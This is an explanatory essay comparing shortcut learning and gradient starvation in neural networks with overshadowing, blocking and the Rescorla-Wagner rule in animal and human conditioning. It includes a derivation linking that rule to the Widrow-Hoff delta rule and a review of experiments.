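# Gradient starvation and shortcut learning as machine-learning analogues of overshadowing

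## Overshadowing in animals and shortcut learning in networks

In animal learning, overshadowing is the effect in which two cues together predict an outcome and the animal responds less to the weaker cue than it would have if it had been trained on that cue alone. Something similar seems to happen in artificial neural networks. When several properties of the data predict the right answer equally well, a network often comes to depend on one of them and learns little about the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, and one mechanism they have proposed for it is gradient starvation. Although the two effects look alike, the resemblance is hard to establish, partly because the two fields collect different evidence. Psychologists compare groups of animals with different training, while machine-learning researchers often train one network and look for inputs on which it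 fails.

### The overshadowing experiment

Commins and Fey (2019), in *Understanding the role of distance, direction and cue salience*, describe the usual design of an overshadowing experiment. One group of animals is trained with a tone and a light presented together before an outcome such as food or a shock. Psychologists call the pair a compound and each cue an element. A second group, the single-cue control, gets only the light before the same outcome, for the same number of trials. The experimenter then presents the light alone to both groups. If the first group responds less, the tone has overshadowed the light.

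Without the second group, the experiment shows nothing about competition. Suppose the animals trained on the compound respond strongly to the tone and weakly to the light. The light may simply be dim, and they might have learned just as little about it without the tone. Only the second group shows how strongly animals respond to the light when they are trained on it alone.

In *Intraperitoneal 8-OH-DPAT reduces competition from contextual but not discrete conditioning cues*, Cassaday and Thur (2019) ran a version of this with 72 rats and a noise in place of the tone. Half the rats received a five-second flashing light followed by a foot shock. The other half received the same light together with an 85-decibel noise, then the same shock. Frightened rats stop drinking, so the experiment measured learning by how much the light slowed a thirsty rat's licking at a water spout. After one session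 of two shocks, the groups differed only marginally (p = 0.066). After a second session, the light slowed licking far more in the light-only rats than in the others (F(1,66) = 50.5, p < 0.001). The experiment mainly tested a serotonin drug, which made no difference to the overshadowing. No group learned about the noise alone, so the results can't show whether the light also reduced learning about the noise.

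The control comparison can also be made within each participant. In *Temporal and Spatial Contiguity Are Necessary for Competition Between Events*, Herrera, Alcalá and colleagues (2022) had people play a space-shooter game in which coloured signals warned of an attack. Each player learned about one signal alone and another as part of a compound, and the experimenters compared responses to the two. They found overshadowing when the attack followed the signals immediately but not after a delay, so presenting cues together does not always produce the effect.

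Blocking is closely related to overshadowing but differs in the order of training. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, illustrate both with a squirrel and a tree that drops fruit and has a distinctive shape and, in one season, a strong smell. In overshadowing, a squirrel meets the shape and smell together from the start and learns mainly about the smell, because the smell is more salient (more noticeable). In the odourless season, it fails to recognize the tree by its shape. In blocking, a squirrel first learns about the shape in the odourless season. When the smell arrives later, the squirrel learns little about it, even though it is more noticeable, because the shape already predicts the fruit.

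The Rescorla-Wagner rule, the standard formula for associative learning, explains both overshadowing and blocking with a single prediction error, which is the outcome minus the combined prediction of all the cues present. The more of the outcome one cue already predicts, the smaller this error is and the less the animal learns about the other cues. Psychologists call overshadowing, blocking and related effects cue competition.

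### How a network learns

A network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons receives each picture as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each unit in the first hidden layer (a layer between input and output) multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds up the results. In a common design, the unit passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Later hidden layers do the same with the numbers they receive. A feature is any property of the picture that the network can compute this way and use to predict the label. It may be as simple as "something bright in the top right corner" or as complex as "has five points".

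The last layer weights the results again and adds them into one score, the logit. A positive logit favours "star" and a negative one favours "moon". A fixed S-shaped function turns the logit into the probability of "star", so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 3 becomes about 95%.

Training starts from arbitrary weights and uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The gradient lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this many thousands of times.

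*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) gives the gradient for a network with one hidden layer. For a given picture, every weight's step is multiplied by the same factor, which is the correct answer (1 for a star) minus the probability that the network currently gives to "star". When the picture is a star, this factor falls from 0.5 at a logit of 0 to about 0.05 at a logit of 3, and every step shrinks with it. This happens whichever feature raised the logit, so even a weight attached to a feature that has contributed nothing so far gets a smaller step.

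Gradient starvation occurs when a network learns one feature more slowly because another feature has already reduced the error that drives learning. Once the network uses the first feature to classify most examples confidently, those examples add almost nothing to the gradient, so the network learns the second feature very slowly, even if that feature predicts the label just as well.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" for what happens when frequent features hold back rarer but equally informative ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the idea to features of unequal strength, with a proof for a simplified kind of network. It also gave a small demonstration in which a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could divide the classes, the network used both coordinates. The points were then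 shifted slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes by a narrow margin. Trained on the shifted points, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Neither longer training, a different optimizer, nor several standard remedies for overfitting made the network use it.

This is closer to an overshadowing experiment than most demonstrations are, because it compares two trained networks that differ mainly in how useful the rival feature was. A full counterpart would add a network trained on the vertical coordinate alone.

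### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave shortcut learning its usual definition. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In one example, the researchers trained a plain three-layer network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the training pictures, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures of the same sort, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

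Nothing in the training data marked that as a mistake. Shape and position agreed with the label equally often, so they had equal predictivity. They differed in availability, which is how easily a given network can extract and use a feature. Availability depends on the network as well as the picture. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut. Shape was the core feature, the one the designer wanted the network to use.

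Geirhos and colleagues compare such networks with rats that learned a maze apparently by the colours of its walls, which was surprising in an animal with such poor colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the different paints. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. (The story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, which the researcher confirmed by email in 2019, so it serves as an illustration and carries little weight as evidence.)

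The rats show a mismatch between what an experimenter meant to test and what an animal learned, but they don't show overshadowing. If rats can barely see the colours, they would also have failed in an odourless maze, so the smell didn't reduce what they learned about colour. The same doubt applies to the stars and moons. To show that position overshadowed shape, one would have to train a second copy of the network for the same number of steps on stars and moons placed at random, and find that it classified by shape better than the first copy did. If the second copy also did no better than guessing, the network was poor at shapes and position did not overshadow them. A network can learn a shortcut without any overshadowing, because a shortcut is defined by what the designer intended and overshadowing by comparison with a control.

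In a footnote, Geirhos and colleagues connect networks that ignore useful evidence with animal conditioning, but they call the effect blocking. Overshadowing is usually the better match in procedure, since a network is ordinarily trained on all its features together from the first step. In practice the distinction is slightly less sharp, because a network may learn the easy feature early, and the rest of its training then resembles blocking, as with the squirrel that already knew the tree's shape.

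### Why a network fails without its shortcut

A network's accuracy can drop by the same amount for three different reasons when its shortcut is removed or points to the wrong answer. The network may have learned too little about the core feature, or it may have learned that feature well but given the shortcut more weight. The test pictures may also be so unlike the training pictures that the network's answers reveal little about what it learned about either feature.

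Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give a clear case of a network that learned the core feature but often let another feature override it. They used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that the network must classify as waterbirds or landbirds. In one version, every waterbird in training appeared against water and every landbird against land. When test pictures mixed birds and backgrounds freely, the network's accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. When the same kinds of bird appeared against plain grey, its accuracy was 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey, which amounts to a single-cue control, reached 95.5%. By this measure, training with the backgrounds reduced what the network learned about birds by about 1.5 percentage points.

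The 38.4% results from how the network combines the bird and the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logit for a whole picture was close to the logit for the bird plus the logit for the background. If a duck adds 2 in favour of "waterbird" and the forest behind it subtracts 5, the answer is "landbird", even if the network has learned to recognise ducks well. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) similarly reports that training methods designed to protect against shortcuts owed their gains largely to better weighting in the last layer, not to better core features.

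The Waterbirds result is limited evidence against overshadowing. The network had already trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, so it may have learned a good deal about birds before any background could compete with them (though Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other data without this pretraining). Accuracy is also an insensitive measure. A bird's contribution to the logit could halve and still have the right sign, leaving accuracy on grey backgrounds unchanged. A psychologist who measures how strongly a rat responds would notice such a change.

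Networks do sometimes underlearn the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of pictures, with an easy handwritten digit above and a harder image below, which was the core feature. A simple classifier could usually identify the lower image's class from the network's internal activity with high accuracy, even when the network's own answers followed the digit entirely. The exception was the most difficult pairing, in which the digit predicted the label perfectly and the lower image was a photograph of a car or a truck. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that ordinary training learns the core feature only if that feature is much less noisy than the shortcut.

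When removing a shortcut changes a network's predictions, the easiest explanation to overlook is that the altered input is unfamiliar, because removing a shortcut usually means covering it with something else. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that a network that has learned to tell 0 from 1 still treats a blacked-out digit as evidence for a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) measured the problem by blacking out small patches of photographs at random. The network's predictions shifted towards certain classes, and the paper attributes the loss of accuracy more to the pictures looking unfamiliar than to the missing content. Including such pictures in training reduced the bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) treats the same distortion as a reason to distrust methods that explain a prediction by deleting parts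 of the input.

Only underlearning corresponds to overshadowing as Rescorla and Wagner explain it. On their account, the animal responds weakly to the light because the light gained little associative strength (how much of the outcome a cue predicts). Outvoting can't be the reason, because the tone is absent from the test.

Psychologists have also had to consider rival explanations of overshadowing. An animal trained with a tone and a light together may respond less to the light alone simply because the situation has changed, which it has not for a control animal trained with the light alone. Sosa and Treviño call this generalization decrement, and it is the animal counterpart of the unfamiliar picture. They also cite reports that responding to the overshadowed cue recovers after the stronger cue has been presented many times without the outcome. If these reports are right, the animal had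 learned more about the weaker cue than its earlier responses showed.

Language-model research uses "overshadowing" in a different sense. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, coined "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where a question contains several conditions and the model's answer follows some at the expense of others, partly because the training text was unbalanced. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) relates the rate of these errors to factors including how much more popular the dominant knowledge is. Both papers study frequent facts crowding out rarer ones in generated text, and neither compares a cue learned alongside others with the same cue learned alone.

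### What the analogy claims

To call shortcut learning a relative of overshadowing is to make four claims, any of which could fail while the others hold.

- Both effects arise from a shared error. What an animal or a network learns about one cue depends on how well all the cues present already predict the outcome together.
- The same properties of cues decide the winner. Salience in animals would have to do the work that availability does in networks, and predictivity would have to count in a similar way in both.
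- The winner takes a similar share. The Rescorla-Wagner rule divides the available associative strength between the cues according to their salience, so a slightly weaker cue should keep nearly half. A network that all but ignores an equally predictive feature has divided things quite differently.
- The neglected cue is in a similar state afterwards. It may be barely learned, or learned and not expressed, and the analogy needs the same answer for the rat's light as for the network's core feature.

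## The Rescorla-Wagner rule as gradient descent

For the simplest kind of network, the claim about a shared error follows from algebra. *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (Rescorla and Wagner, 1972) proposed a formula for how much an animal learns about each cue on each trial. Two engineers had published nearly the same formula in 1960 for training a one-layer network, and their version is gradient descent on squared error. The two fields therefore share at least one model of cue competition, even if animals and larger networks turn out to learn differently.

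### The formula

When cue i is present on a trial, its associative strength changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV).

Vᵢ is the cue's associative strength, and ΔVᵢ is its change on this trial. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. λ, the outcome magnitude, is the most associative strength the outcome can support, and it is zero on a trial without the outcome. The bracketed difference, λ − ΣV, is the prediction error. αᵢ is the cue's salience, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. The strength of an absent cue does not change.

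The rule does not specify where α and β come from. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for conditioning models in which the intensities of the cue and the outcome determine α and β, which then stay constant throughout training.

Rescorla and Wagner wrote that "organisms only learn when events violate their expectations" (quoted in Barto and Sutton, 1981, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*). At the start of training the cues predict nothing, so the error is large and learning is fast. As the total prediction approaches λ, learning slows to a stop. If the outcome then stops coming, λ drops to zero, the error turns negative, and the cues lose strength.

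The 1972 Rescorla-Wagner rule introduced an error based on the summed predictions of all the cues present. As Fixman and colleagues explain, earlier rules by Hull and by Bush and Mosteller gave each cue its own error, λ − Vᵢ. Under such a rule, a rat would learn as much about a light paired with a tone as about a light alone, so there would be no overshadowing.

Blocking follows from this rule. If the light is trained alone until its strength reaches λ, and a tone with zero strength is then added, the error is λ − (λ + 0) = 0, so the tone gains no strength.

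### The same formula in a network

Take a network with one output and no hidden layer. Each cue has an intensity xᵢ, which is zero when the cue is absent, and a weight wᵢ, which training adjusts. The output y is the sum of every weight times its intensity. It predicts the outcome directly, without a classifier's S-shaped function. The loss is the squared error, halved to keep the algebra tidy:

L = ½(λ − y)².

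If wᵢ rises by a tiny amount, y rises by xᵢ times that amount, and the loss falls by (λ − y)xᵢ times that amount. Gradient descent with step size η therefore changes the weight by

Δwᵢ = η(λ − y)xᵢ.

The engineers Widrow and Hoff published this formula in 1960. It is called the Widrow-Hoff rule or the delta rule, where "delta" refers to the difference in the bracket.

To get from weights to associative strengths, let Vᵢ be what cue i contributes to the output, which is wᵢxᵢ. The output y is then just ΣV. Multiplying both sides of the delta rule by xᵢ gives

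ΔVᵢ = ηxᵢ²(λ − ΣV),

which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with αᵢβ equal to ηxᵢ². The provision about absent cues comes free, because a cue with an intensity of zero has a gradient of zero.

Intensity enters this formula twice, because a more intense cue gets a larger step in its weight and each unit of that weight contributes more to the output. If a cue is half as intense, its contribution to the output therefore grows a quarter as fast. This squared dependence comes from the network. The 1972 rule doesn't require it, since α there can be any number between 0 and 1. Because of the square, modest differences in intensity can produce considerable differences in learning speed.

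Sutton and Barto (1981) identified the Rescorla-Wagner rule with the Widrow-Hoff rule in *Toward a modern theory of adaptive networks*. Barto and Sutton's technical report from the same year sets the two formulas side by side. Weights correspond to associative strengths, the network's training signal corresponds to the outcome, and each input x is 1 if its cue is present and 0 if it is absent. Since x² is then always 1 for a cue that is present, the report gives every cue the same learning rate and leaves out salience. Allowing inputs to have graded intensities restores salience. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, writes the rule with a list of such intensities to compare it with the attention layers of certain networks. Sutton, writing alone, also lists the Widrow-Hoff rule among steepest-descent (gradient-descent) procedures.

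The 1981 report treats the match as a surprise because Widrow and Hoff wanted a method for solving sets of linear equations, and the theory of their rule did not address effects like blocking. Six years later, in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, Sutton and Barto (1987) argued that the match was unsurprising because the psychological models and the engineering methods have to meet similar demands. They also pointed out a limitation of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which treats a whole trial as one unit and makes no predictions about timing within it. The rule therefore has no term for the delay that abolished overshadowing in Herrera and colleagues' space-shooter game.

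### A worked example

Suppose a tone has intensity 1 and a light has intensity 0.5. The step size is 0.4, and λ and β are both 1. The tone's salience is 0.4 × 1² = 0.4, and the light's is 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.1. Both cues start with no associative strength.

On the first trial with both cues, the error is 1, so the tone gains 0.4 and the light gains 0.1. Together they now predict half the outcome, so on the second trial the error is 0.5 and the gains are 0.2 and 0.05. The error halves on every trial because the two saliences add up to 0.5.

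| | Error at start of compound trial | Tone, in compound | Light, in compound | Tone, trained alone | Light, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After trial 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After trial 2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| After trial 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| In the long run | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the control, in which the light is trained alone. After three trials, the light has a strength of 0.27 in the control and 0.175 when trained with the tone. With more training, the control approaches 1, while the light trained with the tone never exceeds 0.20.

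The tone is always four times as strong as the light. Both cues start at zero strength, and on every trial the rule multiplies the same error by each cue's salience, so their strengths keep the ratio of the saliences, 0.4 to 0.1. The strengths stop changing when they add up to λ, and each cue's final share of λ is its salience divided by the sum of the saliences.

Salience affects the final split of associative strength only if the cues always appear together. Barto and Sutton simulated a case in which one cue came alone before an outcome of 0.4 on some trials, and came with a second cue before an outcome of 0.6 on others. The strengths settled at 0.4 and 0.2. The trials with the first cue alone determined its strength, and the second cue got the remainder, so the saliences did not affect the result.

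When the cues always appear together, many other splits would predict the outcome just as well. In the example, the loss is zero whenever the tone's weight plus half the light's weight equals 1, so the tone and light weights could be 1 and 0, or 0 and 2. Training ends at 0.8 and 0.4 because the weights start at zero and every step changes them in proportion to the cues' intensities, which keeps their ratio at two to one. Of all the pairs with zero loss, this one has the smallest sum of squares. Barto and Sutton note that, more generally, the Widrow-Hoff rule with a shrinking step size computes the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, a standard way of choosing the smallest solution when many would fit.

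So the loss itself does not favour the tone. The preference comes from the starting point and the route. (The weights alone would also understate it. They differ by a factor of two, but the light's smaller weight multiplies a smaller intensity, so the contributions differ by a factor of four.)

### What the rule predicts about overshadowing

Overshadowing is mutual, so the tone also loses strength to the light, though proportionally less. After three trials with the light, the tone has reached 0.70, against 0.78 alone, a loss of about 11%, while the light has lost about 35%. In the long run, the tone loses 20% and the light 80%. To see the smaller loss, an experimenter would need a group trained on the stronger cue alone, which Cassaday and Thur did not have.

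Overshadowing also varies with salience. A light with nine tenths of the tone's intensity would end with about 45% of the total strength, one with half the intensity would end with 20%, and one with a tenth would end with about 1%. The last figure matters for the comparison with shortcut learning, in which a network may all but ignore a useful feature. The plain rule produces that result without any further mechanism when one feature is ten times as intense as the other.

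Some pair of saliences will fit any split between the two cues, so the prediction is testable only if the saliences are estimated from separate data, such as single-cue training. In the example, each trial with the tone alone removes 40% of the remaining error and each trial with the light alone removes 10%. These rates can be used to predict the four-to-one split before running any compound trials. The same procedure would work for two features of a network's training data, if the rule applied.

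Under this rule, there is no overshadowing on the first trial. Neither cue predicts anything yet, so the error is the full λ whether the light comes alone or with the tone, and the light gains 0.10 either way. The light's strength in the two conditions first differs on the second trial, and the difference grows with further training. This loosely fits Cassaday and Thur's rats, which showed clear overshadowing only after the second session. But most theories of competition would also predict a difference that grows with training, so the result doesn't favor this rule over the others.

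The fourth prediction concerns what happens when the experimenter presents the tone alone after compound training. The tone's strength rises from 0.80 to 1 if the outcome follows and falls to zero if nothing follows. The light's strength stays at 0.20 in both cases because the rule doesn't change the strength of an absent cue. The reports of recovery that Sosa and Treviño cite contradict this prediction.

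Under this rule, more trials with the compound cannot undo overshadowing, but training on the light alone can. Without the tone, the light leaves an error of 0.80, and further trials with the outcome will raise the light's associative strength to 1.

All of these predictions are for equally reliable cues. If one cue is more reliable, salience affects only how long the less reliable cue can stay ahead. Barto and Sutton simulated a pair in which one cue came before every outcome and the other was missing from every fourth. Even when the less reliable cue started with all the associative strength, that strength eventually shifted to the more reliable one.

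This can take a long time. Suppose the tone in the earlier example is missing on every fourth trial, so that the light alone precedes the outcome. The tone's strength rises to about 0.73 by the seventh trial, then declines slowly, and the light doesn't overtake it until trial 25. Eventually the light reaches 1 and the tone falls to zero. Someone who tested this learner after ten trials would conclude that it relied on the tone, a noticeable but unreliable cue, much as a network relies on a shortcut. After several hundred trials, they would find that it relied on the light.

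### What the match depends on

The derivation needs squared error, a single layer, fixed representations of the cues, and compounds that are the sum of their elements.

With squared error, the learning signal is λ − ΣV, which reaches zero once the cues together predict the outcome, so the light stays at 0.20 however long the compound training lasts. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. A smaller difference is that Fixman and colleagues let β take one value on trials with the outcome and another on trials without it. For a network, this means multiplying the loss on each trial by β, so the update is still gradient descent.

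With a single layer, each cue reaches the output through one weight, and the cue's intensity alone determines how much that weight changes for a given error. A hidden layer adds more weights between the cue and the output, so the speed of learning about a cue depends on how large those weights have already grown.

Cue representations are fixed when the cues' intensities, and therefore their saliences, stay constant during training. Psychologists have long disputed this for animals. Fixman and colleagues' simulator includes two models in which a cue's learning rate changes during training. One is based on Mackintosh's 1975 proposal that animals attend to the best available predictors, and the other on Pearce and Hall's proposal that they attend to cues with uncertain consequences. The two models change the learning rate in opposite directions, and Fixman and colleagues say that each has experimental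 support. In a network with hidden layers, training can change the features themselves, so a feature may become easier to use.

Because the Rescorla-Wagner rule adds the strengths of the cues present, it cannot solve some problems. If food follows the tone alone and the light alone, but never the two together, each cue needs a strength of λ, yet their sum must be zero. Fixman and colleagues' simulator lets the user add a configural cue, which is present only when the tone and light occur together. Giving this cue a strength of −2λ solves the problem. A one-layer network has the same limitation, which an extra input for the combination also removes.

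Adding the configural cue also affects overshadowing, because that cue gains part of the associative strength learned on every compound trial. If its salience were 0.1 in the worked example, the tone would settle at about 0.67 instead of 0.80, and the light at about 0.17 instead of 0.20. The configural cue would hold the difference, and it is absent when the experimenter tests either the tone or the light alone.

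## Experiments on overshadowing in animals and people

Experiments confirm only some of the Rescorla-Wagner rule's predictions about overshadowing. Miller, Barnet and Grahame reviewed the rule's successes and failures in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner Model* (1995) and warned against judging other models by whether they agree with it. This warning applies to networks too, because a network that followed the rule exactly would fail to describe animals wherever the rule does.

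### Pavlov's dogs and Kamin's rats

Ivan Pavlov described overshadowing in dogs in 1927, and Kamin (1967) summarises the finding in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*. Pavlov trained dogs on a compound of two stimuli that differed greatly in intensity. When he later presented the weaker one alone, the dogs did not respond, although dogs could learn about it when it was trained separately. Kamin noticed that at least some of the dogs had been conditioned to the stronger stimulus in earlier experiments, so part of what Pavlov called overshadowing may have been blocking.

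Kamin used rats without such a history. Hungry rats pressed a bar for food, and four times a day a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing during the signal.

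After eight shocks signalled by the light and noise together, the median ratio for the light alone was 0.05. In rats that had first received sixteen shocks signalled by the noise, the ratio after the same eight compound trials was 0.45. Rats that had never been shocked with the light on scored 0.44, so the rats trained first with the noise had apparently learned nothing about the light. Kamin called this effect, known as blocking, robust and easy to reproduce. However, Sosa and Treviño describe a later series of 15 failures to reproduce it in mice and several strains of rat, which another researcher attributed largely to insensitive tests and the choice of cues.

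Kamin found complete overshadowing harder to produce than blocking. When he trained inexperienced rats with the light and an 80-decibel noise, every rat he tested afterwards showed some fear of each. In a thesis from Kamin's university, Theodor (1965) varied the intensity of one of the two cues. Overshadowing appeared only when rats learned much more slowly about one cue than about the other. Otherwise the usual result was summation, in which the effects of the two cues add up.

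These results agree with the rule that a large difference in salience produces strong overshadowing, but they are less informative about small differences. A ratio of 0.05 is already close to zero, and a control group trained on the light alone could hardly have scored much lower. The light could therefore have lost considerable associative strength without Kamin detecting it.

### From responses to associative strength

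The rule predicts associative strength, but experimenters measure bar presses, licks or ratings. To connect the two, they usually assume only that a stronger cue produces at least as strong a response. This assumption lets them test which of two cues is stronger, but not measure each cue's share of λ.

Suppose a rat stops pressing completely once a cue's strength reaches half of λ. Two equally salient cues trained together would each end at half of λ, so each would stop the rat as completely as a cue trained alone. The experimenter would find no overshadowing even though the rule was correct. A weak response can also be misleading, because it can result from generalization decrement (the effect of a changed situation).

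Each test without the outcome also teaches the animal that the outcome may not come. Kamin gave four test trials but based his results on the first.

Salience is also difficult to estimate from behaviour. Sosa and Treviño discuss measuring it by an animal's movements as it turns towards a cue, but when two cues occur together these movements can interfere with each other, and an animal that expects food may approach the food instead. The speed of learning is a better guide, but if salience changes with experience, a learning curve reflects both the cue's initial salience and any later changes. Sosa and Treviño suggest that the cleanest measure would be the response after a single pairing, although one observation per animal gives little statistical power. Saliences estimated from single-cue training can therefore predict the result of compound training only if they stay the same.

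### Strong cues and weak cues

Under the rule, two equally salient cues trained together should overshadow each other, and in the long run each should have half the strength it would have gained alone. Earlier in training, more salient cues should lose more. After three trials together, two cues with a salience of 0.4 each have a strength of about 0.50, compared with 0.78 for the same cue trained alone, a loss of 37%. Two cues with a salience of 0.1 each have a strength of 0.24, compared with 0.27 alone, a loss of 10%.

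Animal experiments have found the opposite. *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning* (Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay, 2023) cites Mackintosh's 1976 work on stimulus intensity, in which overshadowing tended to weaken when both cues were highly salient. Sosa and Treviño cite evidence that overshadowing occurs between two weak cues but not between two strong ones. A limit on how strongly animals can respond might explain this, since a strong cue may still produce a full response at half its usual strength.

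Alcalá and colleagues tested the effect of salience in people. They recruited 120 participants online and analysed the data from 99. The participants had to work out which signs on an imaginary machine warned of an electric shock. Each sign was a coloured square, a Chinese character or a character on a coloured square. None of the participants knew Chinese. After seeing each sign eight times, they rated how likely each colour and character was to lead to a shock, from 0 to 100.

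Colours that had appeared with a character scored on average 14.5 points below colours trained alone, and characters that had appeared with a colour scored 16.3 points below characters trained alone. So each type of cue overshadowed the other, as the rule predicts. But because participants found colours easier to learn, the rule also predicts a clearly larger loss for characters than for colours, at least if ratings track associative strength.

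When participants saw each sign for only one second, the results were closer to the rule's prediction. Colours significantly overshadowed characters, but not vice versa. At three seconds the pattern reversed, and at nine seconds each overshadowed the other. Each group had only 32 to 35 people, and ratings varied widely, so some of these differences may be noise. Alcalá and colleagues concluded that relative salience had no clear effect on the amount of overshadowing.

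### From one trial to many

The rule predicts no overshadowing on the first trial, but Sosa and Treviño cite three experiments by James and Wagner as evidence against this. After a single pairing of a compound with shock, either element alone suppressed rats' licking less than the whole compound did.

That result is consistent with the rule. In the earlier worked example, one compound trial gives the tone a strength of 0.40 and the light 0.10, so the compound has 0.50 and should produce a stronger response than either element. It would contradict the rule if rats responded less to an element after one compound trial than other rats did after one trial with that element alone. Herrera and colleagues note that researchers have reported overshadowing after one trial, including in people. Even with a proper control, generalization decrement could produce the difference.

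Herrera and colleagues cite studies of rodents and people in which additional training reduced overshadowing, whereas the rule predicts that overshadowing grows with training. They also cite studies in which overshadowing weakened when signals lasted longer or trials followed one another more closely. The rule makes no predictions about either effect.

### Gaps and potentiation

The space-shooter experiments by Herrera and colleagues give the clearest human evidence that timing matters. Players could hide in a safe area where they could neither gain nor lose points, so their time there showed whether they expected an attack. The table gives the p-value for the difference between the signal trained alone and the one trained in a compound, during the last second of each signal at test.

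| Experiment | People | Trials per signal | Attack follows at once | Attack follows after a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 per condition | 16 | p = 0.001 | 3 s: p = 0.083; 9 s: p = 0.76 |
| 2 | 14 per group | 4 | p = 0.031 | about 3 s: p = 0.64 |
| 3A, shorter signals | 20 per group | 8 | p = 0.038 | about 3 s: p = 0.78 |
| 3B, shorter signals and more time between trials | 20 per group | 8 | p = 0.005 | about 3 s: p = 0.72 |

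Overshadowing was significant every time there was no gap and never when there was one. However, a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in another do not show that the groups differ. Direct tests of whether the gap changed the amount of overshadowing were not significant in experiments 2, 3A and 3B. The lowest p-value was 0.087, in experiment 3B.

Hiding during the signal was also a less sensitive measure when there was a gap. By the end of training in the first experiment, players who faced a gap hid no more during signals that predicted an attack than during signals that didn't, and waited to hide until the gap. Herrera and colleagues therefore also compared hiding during the gap, and again found no difference between the signal trained alone and the one trained in a compound.

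Herrera and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with rats in which the change was larger. When a shock came immediately after a loud tone and a soft clicker, the tone overshadowed the clicker. This did not happen when the shock came 10 seconds later, and with a gap of 20 seconds, the rats feared the clicker more than they would have without the tone.

Psychologists use the term "potentiation" for this strengthening of one cue by another. It is best known from taste aversion, in which an animal becomes ill after eating or drinking and later avoids the flavour. An odour that would produce a weak aversion on its own can produce a stronger one when it is presented with a distinctive taste. Alcalá and colleagues cite further examples from fear conditioning and spatial learning.

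The rule could account for a loss of overshadowing after a gap if the gap lowers the learning rate β, because the cues would then gain strength more slowly and affect each other less in the same number of trials. But the rule can't produce potentiation from two cues that start with no strength. Any strength the companion cue gains reduces the shared error, so the companion can only reduce learning about the other cue or leave it unchanged.

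Herrera and colleagues favour the explanation that the animal treats the tone and clicker as separate, competing cues when there is no gap, but as a single event when the gap is long. In the second case, hearing the clicker later would bring back the memory of the whole event. They acknowledge that no formal theory yet includes this idea.

### The redundancy effect

The most direct challenge to the rule comes from *The fate of redundant cues* (Jones and Pearce, 2014). Jones and Pearce trained 24 rats with five cues, A, B, C, X and Y. Sugar water followed A alone, A with X, and B with Y, but not C with Y. X was redundant because A already predicted the sugar. Y was redundant because it came equally often with and without sugar, while B and C predicted whether sugar would come.

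If training is long enough and all the saliences are equal, the rule gives each cue a definite strength. A's strength must reach λ because A predicts the sugar on its own. The strengths of A and X must also sum to λ, so X's strength is zero.

For the other three cues, B + Y must equal λ and C + Y must equal zero. These conditions allow many solutions, but the starting values determine which one is reached. Y is present on every trial with B or C and changes by the same amount as whichever one it accompanies. Since all three start at zero, Y always equals B + C. Substituting λ − Y for B and −Y for C gives Y = λ − 2Y, so Y = λ/3.

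| Cue | Trials and outcomes | Final strength under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sugar, both alone and with X | λ |
| B | Sugar, with Y | 2λ/3 |
| Y | Sugar with B, none with C | λ/3 |
| X | Sugar, with A | 0 |
| C | No sugar, with Y | −λ/3 |

Rats should therefore respond more to Y than to X. Unequal saliences change Y's share but can't reverse the order in the long run, because X always ends at zero and Y above it.

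The rats did the reverse, visiting the sugar dispenser more during X than during Y (p = 0.002) in the first test after 24 sessions, and more during B than during either. The difference between X and Y was absent from a second test, but it remained significant when Jones and Pearce averaged the two tests (p = 0.032). Pearce and three colleagues had earlier found the effect in rats and pigeons, but in those experiments Y had appeared twice as often as X, so the animals might have grown used to Y. Jones and Pearce presented X and Y equally often and still found the effect.

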